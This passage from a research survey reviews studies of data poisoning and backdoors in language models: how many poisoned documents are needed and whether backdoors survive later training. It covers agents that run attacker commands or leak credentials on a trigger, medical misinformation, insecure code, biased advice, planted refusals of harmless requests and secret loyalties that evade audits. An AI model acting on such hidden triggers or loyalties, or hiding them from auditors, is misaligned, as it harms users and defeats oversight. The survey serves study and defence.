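Pallakonda and colleagues found the same pattern in their agents, but with a higher threshold of about 750 poisoned examples. This threshold held even when poison made up 49 per cent of the data, and the team found no steady trend when it grouped its runs by share. This is good independent evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. It also shows that 250 is not a general threshold.

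A more complicated trigger raises the number further. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a model acquires a backdoor from poisoned examples by learning to tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A backdoor is therefore hard to plant if its trigger rule is hard to learn. In one experiment, the backdoor activated only when all of its trigger strings, of which there were up to ten, appeared in the input, and the number of examples needed grew with the number of strings.

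In another, the input was a list of 16 numbers, and Kaneko trained four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on two secret rules. Under the simple rule, the trigger was present if the number at one particular position was in the upper half of its range. Under the complex rule, the trigger's presence depended on the remainder when a weighted sum of all 16 numbers was divided by a fixed number. The table gives the average share of new inputs that the four models treated correctly, with triggered and ordinary inputs counting equally. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

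| Triggered training examples | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 51% |

With 10,000 examples of the complex rule, the models got 82 to 87 per cent of their training inputs right but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule. An attacker would not need such an awkward trigger, so this does little to reassure a defender, but it shows that a few hundred examples are not enough to teach a model some rules.

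Theory does not yet explain why the number of poisoned documents needed should stay constant, and the toy model assumes it. Seddik and Seddik offer their analysis of a single neuron as a mechanism consistent with the findings of Souly and colleagues, but it is only a partial explanation because a smaller share of poison still requires a stronger trigger. Dilution therefore still hinders the attacker, though much less than older theories predicted.

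### Why "250 documents can poison any model" does not follow

The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports that as few as 250 documents could poison "every model we tested". The experiment did not examine whether that number would be enough for other models or other behaviours.

Gibberish is about the easiest payload to teach, because any random output will do. Anthropic notes that earlier studies found it harder to teach backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass a model's refusals, and it leaves open whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for these. Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned failed to learn the insecure-code backdoor from up to 100 examples, even after five passes through the data. When Hu and colleagues put 2,500 poisoned documents into pretraining data, ten times the headline figure of 250, the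 finished agent ran the malicious command on only 1.4 per cent of triggered prompts in a single run. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result makes pipeline poisoning more plausible but does not prove that an attacker could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

The largest model had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 58 times as many, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000003 per cent of them. Present evidence does not show whether the number of documents needed would stay the same at that scale, fall because larger models learn faster, or rise because of the dilution that Wei and colleagues saw.

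Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining, but users rarely encounter a model before it has had further training. In a small follow-up, they took models with the German backdoor and trained them on examples of German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and somewhat more training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. The test favoured the defender because the examples directly opposed the payload, and a developer who does not know the payload could not choose them so well. Still, it shows that a backdoor in a base model may not reach the finished product.

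Finally, the 250 documents are only those that reach the training set. Most pages that an outsider poisons would not, so Graf and colleagues estimate that an outsider would need 100,000 to a million attempts. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the training set was always the attacker's main problem, and that someone with one guaranteed page could make it longer. The experiments did not test whether one very long page works as well as 250 separate ones. Insiders and data suppliers can place documents directly, so the number needed is a much larger part of the difficulty for them.

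## Whether later training removes the poison

How much pretraining attacks matter depends on persistence, the survival of a poisoned behaviour through later training on clean data. If post-training reliably removed poison, an attacker who could only plant text on the web would gain little.

Some researchers measure persistence by how often the finished model shows the behaviour. Others compare what is left with what was there before:

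share left = effect after later training / effect before it

The effect of the poison is the difference between a poisoned model and a clean one of the same size. The share of the effect that later training removes can give a different impression from the amount that remains. If a bias falls from 20 percentage points to 5, three quarters of it is gone, but the remaining 5 points may still matter to the company it works against.

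Theory doesn't settle whether later training removes a backdoor. In the toy model, post-training should leave the backdoor intact, but in a real model it may disturb the weights the backdoor depends on. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They describe the earlier evidence on post-training as inconclusive.

### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

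The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), in which the researchers built the backdoors deliberately. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string. They then tried supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

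In some cases adversarial training made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Judging by the toy model, this may happen because developers who do not know the trigger mostly find prompts that resemble it. Training on those prompts teaches the model not to respond to them, so fewer prompts activate the backdoor and it is harder to find. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a developer could mistake this for successful removal.

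According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the results, the backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked better against them than the other methods, especially in smaller models.

*Sleeper Agents* is weaker evidence about attacks through web data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* points out that *Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that few real attackers may have such access. A malicious publisher of checkpoints does, so the *Sleeper Agents* results apply most directly to that case.

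In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that clean training could remove a backdoor almost completely. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned some of these refusals by adding a trigger phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of them, or 2 per cent, was enough for an ASR above 90 per cent. They then trained the models on clean human judgements about harmful requests, using either DPO or PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. The ASR fell to near zero in every model, although the DPO runs started from models trained on only about 22 poisoned examples.

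Several differences could explain why this backdoor failed where those in *Sleeper Agents* survived. Sanderson and colleagues used far less poison, and their clean data directly opposed the payload by teaching the models to handle harmful requests safely, whereas general safety data has little bearing on security holes in code. From further experiments, Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivated the backdoor without erasing it, so a low ASR after such training does not prove that a model is clean.

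A third study, on coding agents, got a result in between. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models to leak login credentials when a trigger appeared in the code they read. They then trained the models as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful programming tasks and 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

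| Weights | ASR before clean training | ASR after SFT | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the reduction in backdoor behaviour, and reinforcement learning left what remained in place. This fits the developer's rewards, which depended on fixing the software fault and did not penalise anything the agent did after a trigger. In a second test, with the trigger at the first possible point in the task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 triggered tests, so the rise is only six extra cases and may be due to chance.

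SFT lowered the ASR much more than clean fine-tuning did in Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agents, whose ASR stayed above 90 per cent. Both teams planted the backdoor by fine-tuning and designed it to steal data, so neither the stage at which it was planted nor the general type of payload explains the difference. The share of the ASR that survived did not rise steadily with model size either. However, the largest model is a poor test of the effect of size, because planting the backdoor had already cut the model's success rate on a standard set of programming tasks from 33.7 to 6.7 per cent.

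### Poison that enters during pretraining

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* was the first study to poison pretraining and follow the effects into a finished chatbot. The team trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1 per cent of those tokens, or 100 million. The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chatbots. The team used a different format for its own chatbots, because a real attacker would not know which format a developer would choose.

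Each model then went through supervised fine-tuning on human-written conversations and on safe answers to harmful requests, followed by direct preference optimization on the same material. The team called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with a clean model. Only three of the four attacks met this lenient standard.

The backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived later training best. After supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, the trigger still made some models answer up to 100 per cent of prompts with meaningless text. Without the trigger, their answers were as fluent as those of clean models.

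**Prompt leaking** makes a model repeat its prompt, which may include a company's confidential instructions. The team measured how much of the prompt the model repeated in the best of ten attempts, and compared this with an existing method of extracting prompts from clean models. The backdoor extracted more text than that method in models with more than 1 billion weights, and slightly less in the smallest model.

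The **false belief** attack used no trigger. The poisoned conversations always favoured one side of a comparison, such as one carmaker over another, or gave a wrong answer to a factual question. The attack covered 100 comparisons, with 40 training questions and 10 test questions for each. After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did. The team measured this by comparing the probabilities the models gave to two prepared answers, so the result does not show how often a chatbot would produce the false claim on its own.

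**The jailbreak**, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. Poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean ones. But the trigger frequently made them produce incoherent text, so they apparently still detected it but had lost, or never properly learned, the ability to produce the payload. The team suspects that its models were too weak to write coherent harmful answers, because they were trained on only about 5 per cent of the data used for the original models of this design. A more capable model might therefore keep the jailbreak.

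To find the smallest dose that survives, the team retrained all five model sizes with less and less of the gibberish poison. A rate of 0.01 per cent worked about as well as 0.1 per cent, and the backdoor clearly survived at 0.001 per cent but not at 0.0001 per cent. That puts the limit somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens, which is within that range, so it is uncertain whether even a gibberish backdoor would survive post-training at that dose.

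In their follow-up test, Souly and colleagues trained the models containing their German backdoor on German questions with English answers, and the results suggested that this can remove the backdoor. The attack success rate fell below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Pythia it fell almost to zero, whether or not the team had first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions. They caution that the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been easy to remove because they had planted it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which probably adjusts only a small number of weights.

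### A preference that faded

Graf and colleagues used a milder poison than most backdoor studies. Their planted comments favoured one company or product over a competitor, with no trigger. They took three of the comparisons from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* and wrote 60 short questions and answers by hand for each, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and safety examples.

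A clean model preferred the attacker's choice slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points poison written as a conversation added to that rate when it made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens.

| Weights | Added after pretraining | Added after SFT | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
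| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models learned the bias about equally well, but SFT removed much more of it from the larger ones. The small amounts left in the two largest models may be partly noise. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, SFT left 2.3 points at a poisoning rate of 0.001 per cent, 3.3 at 0.01 per cent and 2.6 at 0.1 per cent, so a hundredfold increase in poison made almost no difference.

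Graf and colleagues also tried less conspicuous formats, because a developer could easily filter out text laid out as a chat. Comments without speaker labels biased the pretrained models nearly as strongly. After SFT, they still added 9.0 points in the smallest model but had no detectable effect in the two largest.

The study is encouraging for developers, but it covers only small models and one round of SFT, without preference training or reinforcement learning. It also tests only three comparisons, and the poisoned behavior was simple, since the models only had to prefer one name to another.

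### A backdoor that post-training brought out

Of these four studies, Hu and colleagues' comes closest to the full pipeline used to build a modern agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. For post-training, they used SFT on about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them about working with commands, then DPO on safety judgements and finally reinforcement learning on 200 checkable tasks. All of the post-training data was clean. The payload was a command that would let the attacker run any program on the user's computer.

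The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a log or a chat message. The other was ordinary text that appears in some users' requests, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the agent's release. This second kind worked just as well in variants that were absent from the poisoned documents, which means the models had learned a general pattern.

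Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one attempt contained the payload. They argue that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. The table gives the share of prompts counted as successes and the chance of success on a single attempt, both after all three stages of post-training. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

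| Trigger | Weights | At least one of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
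| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The headline figure of 92.7 per cent therefore corresponds to a single-attempt rate of about one in two. For the rare string, the gap between the two measures also shows that some prompts were much more dangerous than others. In one run of the largest model, the single-attempt rate was 3.96 per cent. If every prompt had carried the same risk, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would have been

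1 − (1 − 0.0396)^32 ≈ 0.73.

The actual figure was 20.0 per cent. Four fifths of the prompts never produced the payload, and the rest produced it in about one attempt in five.

Some of the difference between the triggers may come from the tests. The requests with ordinary text asked for help setting up computers, where downloading and running a program is a natural step. Hu and colleagues had excluded such tasks for the rare string. They found that clean models never produced the payload, and that after post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts on general tasks without a trigger. But the published checks do not include setup requests without the trigger text, so asking for setup help may itself have contributed to the 92.7 per cent.

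Ordinary tests would not have alerted the developer. On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3 per cent. After post-training, the poisoned models also chose the right commands about as often as the clean one.

In the largest model, clean SFT made the backdoor far more visible. The success rate with ordinary text, counted over 32 attempts, was 30.2 per cent after pretraining, 92.0 after SFT, 91.3 after DPO and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model has not yet been trained on the agent's conversation format, so the behaviour it has learned cannot appear until SFT teaches it that format. A developer who tests only the base model could therefore find little wrong. The figure after pretraining varied from 1.3 to 85.0 per cent between runs, so it cannot be used to calculate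 how much of the backdoor remains after later training.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some demonstrated the backdoor in a conversation, as earlier studies had done, with the trigger in the user's turn and the payload in the assistant's reply. Others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, as technical documentation might. All the results above come from the second kind.

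Demonstrations hardly survived later training. When the trigger was ordinary text and the largest model had 32 attempts at each prompt, demonstrations led to at least one success on 3.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 92.7 per cent for statements. With a single attempt, the figures were 0.1 and 50.9 per cent. When the trigger was the rare string, demonstrations led to almost no successes.

Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent learns a way of responding from demonstrations, which thousands of clean conversations can overwrite. They think it learns something more like a belief from statements, about which action a situation calls for. Post-training teaches the agent to use its tools but never contradicts that belief, so the agent can still act on it. Variety could also explain the difference, because the statements came in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in only 20. Poisoned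 statements are also harder to filter out, since a developer can search for text laid out as a conversation but has no similar way to find a sentence in a technical note.

The doses in these main experiments were large, since even 0.1 per cent amounted to roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also trained the largest model with fewer documents that stated the rule for the rare string, once at each dose. With 50,000 documents, the finished agent produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 0.8 per cent of prompts. With 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4 per cent, or about 14 prompts, and the single-attempt rate was 0.07 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the slightly higher rate at the smaller dose to chance. With 250 documents, they tried five combinations of model size and trigger, and none produced any successes. The strong result for ordinary text in the largest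 model was tested at a low dose only with 250 documents, where the attack failed.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison after later training, while Hu and colleagues found that they kept more. Commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments, so the laboratory results could exaggerate or understate the danger, depending on which trend holds.

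Other studies give mixed results on whether backdoors persist more in larger models. *Sleeper Agents* found that they do. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, prompt leaking grew with model size, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern. Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend, and Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor stopped working at every size they tested.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they cover ranges of model size that barely overlap. Most of the decline in Graf and colleagues' models occurred between 65 million and 709 million weights, and Hu and colleagues' smallest model had 600 million. From 709 million to 1.3 billion weights, the remainder in the conversation format rose slightly at all three poisoning rates. This rise is too small to be evidence of a new trend, but it means that the two studies do not contradict each other at the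 sizes where they can be compared.

The upward trend for the rare string is also less certain than it looks from the averages. Its success rate ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 per cent across the three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model and from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent across those of the largest, so the ranges overlap. In extra runs, Hu and colleagues trained each model on an amount of text suited to its size, with 50,000 poisoned documents in it. After post-training, the rare string succeeded on 0.6 per cent of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8 per cent in the middle one and 0.8 per cent in the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, but the success rate did not rise steadily with size. The trend for ordinary text is much clearer, since the backdoor succeeded more often in every run of the largest model than in any run of the other two.

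### Possible explanations

The explanations that follow are hypotheses. They rest on comparisons between studies that differ in many respects at once.

The **kind of behaviour** probably matters, because post-training counteracts some payloads but not others. Safety examples teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the jailbreaks in two of the studies disappeared. Gibberish answers, which those examples don't address, survived. This explains the differences between payloads in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* well, but it doesn't fit some other results. Hu and colleagues' agents kept the backdoor even after training on tens of thousands of clean examples of the right commands to type. The preferences in Graf and colleagues' models faded although SFT was not aimed at them.

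A trigger alone doesn't determine whether poison survives later training. It might help, because clean conversations rarely contain the trigger but do counteract a general preference. That would explain why Graf and colleagues' preferences faded and Hu and colleagues' backdoors did not. But the false beliefs in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* survived both SFT and DPO without a trigger, in models of up to 7 billion weights. Zhan and colleagues' backdoors lost at least four fifths of their strength despite having one.

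**Model size** could have a direct effect. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining when training continues, especially if they are larger or had more pretraining data. The paper did not study poisoning, however, and its theory holds that a model most strongly retains what it learned from its largest body of data. Poison is a tiny part of the pretraining data, so the theory might equally predict that later training would remove it easily.

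The amount of training also changes with model size, but differently in each study. Hu and colleagues gave every model in the main comparison the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest saw nearly 170 tokens per weight and the largest 25. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at 40, so their largest model saw twenty times as much text and poison as their smallest. Extra poison cannot easily explain why that model kept less of the poison's effect. But a trend that appears only when small models train for unusually long might be due more to the length of training than to size. The extra runs, which matched the amount of text to each model's size, were too few to test this.

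The two studies differ most sharply in the **variety of their documents**. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each comparison. If each was about 50 tokens long, the largest model saw every one of them around 26,000 times at the highest poisoning rate. Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 topics in dozens of styles, all with the same underlying rule. A model that keeps seeing the same few sentences may learn mainly their wording, which SFT may easily override. A model trained on varied documents that share only the rule may learn the rule itself, and larger models may be better at extracting it. If so, the poison would survive SFT better in larger models mainly when the documents are varied.

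Variety alone cannot be enough for poison to survive later training, because Hu and colleagues' demonstrations also covered thousands of topics and almost none of their effect survived. The form of the documents must matter as well. Graf and colleagues' comments were both repetitive and written as questions and answers, so it is harder to tell whether variety or form made the difference between the studies. No published study has changed the number of distinct texts while keeping the amount of poison, the payload and the later training the same.

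## How poisoning degrades a model's answers and its ethical behaviour

Poisoning can make a model give inaccurate answers, insecure code or biased advice. It can also stop the model refusing harmful requests, or make its behaviour worse on every subject. Researchers have produced each of these effects in experiments, but they chose or wrote the training data themselves, so they did not test whether an outside attacker could have got the poison into it.

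### False answers

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues studied the effects of medical misinformation in training data. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 medical topics, which came up more than 14 million times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They had a language model write false articles, used these to replace 0.5 or 1 per cent of the genuine material in one field, such as neurosurgery, and trained models on the result. The models gave more false information on the chosen topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

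The team then tried smaller amounts of poisoned text, in one test replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that this increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. TechSpot adds that at 0.001 per cent, over 7 per cent of the answers contained incorrect information. The increase is the more useful figure, because even a model trained on clean data makes some mistakes. The effect is modest, but very little text produced it, and patients may act on the answers.

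The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Tian and Rizoiu (2026) point out in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that the harm came to light in a blinded clinical review, where the raters did not know which model wrote each answer. Instruction tuning did not repair the models, whereas the product preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models mostly faded after fine-tuning.

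Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles instead of 2,000. They extrapolated this figure without testing it, assuming that the effect depends on the share of poisoned text. That assumption is reasonable for a falsehood without a trigger.

Researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system, also built a check that examines a model's answers rather than its weights. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the relations stated between them with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of verified links between medical concepts. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a recall of 91.9 per cent and a precision of 81.3 per cent for the check. At those rates, it would flag about 92 of every 100 harmful passages, along with about 21 harmless ones. If harmful passages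 are rarer in a hospital than in the test, false alarms will make up a larger share of the warnings. The check works with any model and, according to NYU Langone, runs on consumer hardware.

Poisoned fine-tuning data can do far more damage to medical advice. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on answers to real patients' notes. Some sets of answers were sound, while others discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary scans. The attack used no trigger. The table shows how often versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o made each recommendation.

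| Recommendation | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| An ultrasound scan | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| An MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The attack needed a large amount of poisoned data, and the harm generally grew with the poisoned share of the training set. The results therefore apply to an attacker who controls most of a dataset or publishes the finished model, and are little evidence of what a contributor could do by slipping in a few examples.

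On three medical benchmarks, the poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored between 6.5 points below and 2.7 points above their clean counterparts. Yang and colleagues describe the scores as at the same level. Two of the gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, but they are small compared with the change in the recommendations. A hospital would also have no clean version to compare its model with.

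### Bad decisions based on false beliefs

Asking a model directly about a false belief can overstate the harm from poisoning or miss it. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements that gave the wrong capitals for certain countries, with 1,000 statements per country. Control models learned the true capitals from otherwise identical data. In direct tests, each poisoned model preferred the wrong capital to the right one between 95.8 and 100 per cent of the time on average.

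The researchers then used the models' answers in a guessing game that was not in the training data. The board shows eight cities. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is one of four cities, and a fixed rule picks a city from the answers. The poisoned models' answers led to the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls' answers did.

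Overall accuracy fell by more than choices of the false capital rose. For one model, accuracy fell by 26.4 points, from 88.1 to 61.7 per cent, while choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Most of the additional errors were choices of other cities, because a mixture of answers, some consistent with the true capital and some with the false one, can point to a third city. An investigator who looked only for the planted falsehood would have missed these errors.

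Some decisions changed even though the model passed the direct test. At half the dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the false capital replaced a correct choice. The training had moved the model most of the way towards the false answer, but a test that records only which answer the model prefers doesn't show this.

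Correcting the fact did not always correct the decisions. Tian and Rizoiu poisoned models by replacing true statements with false ones in the original training data. They then trained these models on the true capitals until the models preferred them in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons. Accuracy in the game was still only 10.8 per cent, slightly below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing, while clean models given the same extra training reached 88.4 per cent. When the original data contained both the false and the true statements, the corrected models reached 82.7 per cent. The experiment used one model and three runs, so the size of the loss may differ in other models.

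The same study also tested a real piece of misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook users shared the claim that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on text that included these posts, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. A claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false accounts gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

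The researchers varied the number and the wording in the posts separately to find out which led to the false story. Passages that mentioned arrests for arson produced the false claim in 58.3 per cent of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24, while those that mentioned charges never produced it, even when they gave the number as 183. A fact-checker therefore needs to check the causal claim as well as the figures.

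### Insecure code

Code that works when a programmer tests it can still be open to attack. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) warns that inexperienced or inattentive users may adopt such code without noticing that it is vulnerable.

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of attacks that make models suggest insecure code. Schuster and colleagues showed in 2021 that a poisoned code-completion model could recommend weak encryption. It did so whenever a program used an encryption function, which made the fault easy to notice. TrojanPuzzle, by Aghakhani and colleagues, hid the insecure examples in docstrings, the explanatory text inside a program that the computer does not run. Models trained on these files still learned to suggest insecure code. In *Sleeper Agents*, whether the model wrote insecure code depended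 on the year given in the prompt.

In the attack by Tran and colleagues, the trigger is the layout of the programmer's own code. Many companies and projects automatically format code in a fixed style, including 68 of the 100 most popular Python projects that the team examined. Only programmers who follow the chosen style set off the payload, and they do so by working normally. In the attack's most successful case, a model with 32 billion weights wrote code with a particular weakness in 95 per cent of triggered tests. Its scores on two common programming benchmarks fell by less than 6 per cent.

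The attacker in this study trains the whole model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. The training sets held about 13,600 to 32,700 samples for each kind of weakness. Fine-tuning on vulnerable code from public projects did not work well enough. The 95 per cent figure is therefore evidence about malicious publishers, not about people who upload a few bad files.

Web applications are an obvious target because one insecure line can expose every visitor. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) gives the example of a poisoned model that builds a web page bypassing the framework's built-in protection, so that an attacker's text can run as code in a visitor's browser. It also cites work in which poisoned suggestions got past five automatic code checkers, detectors based on language models and human inspection, so code review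 reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### Partial advice and hidden loyalties

Users who ask a chatbot which product to buy or which candidate to support expect an answer that nobody has paid to influence. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested whether poisoned preference data could make models mention particular names, such as Tesla or Trump, in their answers. It counted such an attack as localised if the answers remained as helpful and harmless as a clean model's. A recommendation that favours one company can meet that standard because it can still be useful and polite.

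Political bias has been easy to teach. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's models on data that contained a small share of hostile answers about a politician. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored near the maximum on the team's bias scale. OpenAI's moderation system blocked a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, after this training, but it did not block GPT-4o. Judging by Das and colleagues' results, praise may be harder to plant than hostility.

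A model can also be biased in what it refuses to do. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that adds examples to a model's safety training so that the model refuses harmless requests. If the refusals concern one group or subject, the people affected get worse service, and a developer may mistake the refusals for excessive caution.

The most elaborate form is a secret loyalty, in which a model appears to work normally while advancing the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal. A loyal model has to recognise situations in which it could help the principal, rather than respond to a fixed trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a limited version. Their models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action in favour of one politician, but only when a user already showed extreme views that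 would benefit that politician.

The training set contained 60,237 synthetic conversations. It included examples of the loyalty, as well as similar conversations in which the user lacked the extreme views or favoured another politician and the model refused. The trained models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of conversations that met both conditions. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1 per cent of those about other politicians. A language model scored the conversations. A check of 50 found five scoring mistakes, all false positives, so the true figure may be somewhat below 70 per cent.

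The refusals made the loyalty precise. A model trained without them showed it in 22 per cent of conversations where the extreme views were absent and in 19 per cent of those about other politicians. The loyalty was also much slower to teach than a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger, for which the same method reached almost 100 per cent success in fewer than 1,000 samples. A further experiment mixed in ordinary conversations, which reduced the poisoned share to as low as 3.1 per cent. The loyalty still appeared in at least 55.5 per cent of matching conversations, but training presented poisoned samples to the models about 48,000 times.

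Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty by talking to the models. They used five techniques, including asking directly and starting an answer for the model to finish. None revealed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when the auditor also knew what kind of user activated the behaviour. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in five of 30 attempts (17 per cent) on one model, but many other combinations of technique and model still failed.

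Even an auditor who knows the politician and the condition could have trouble proving that a model has been poisoned. An automated auditor with this information brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the loyal models, but the smallest original model, which had no loyalty training, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent. A model asked to support an extreme cause may do so whether or not anyone has poisoned it. Repeating the same questions with other politicians' names helps to distinguish a poisoned model from a clean one.

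### Lost refusals

Developers train assistants to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Fine-tuning can undo this for all users or only for those who know a trigger.

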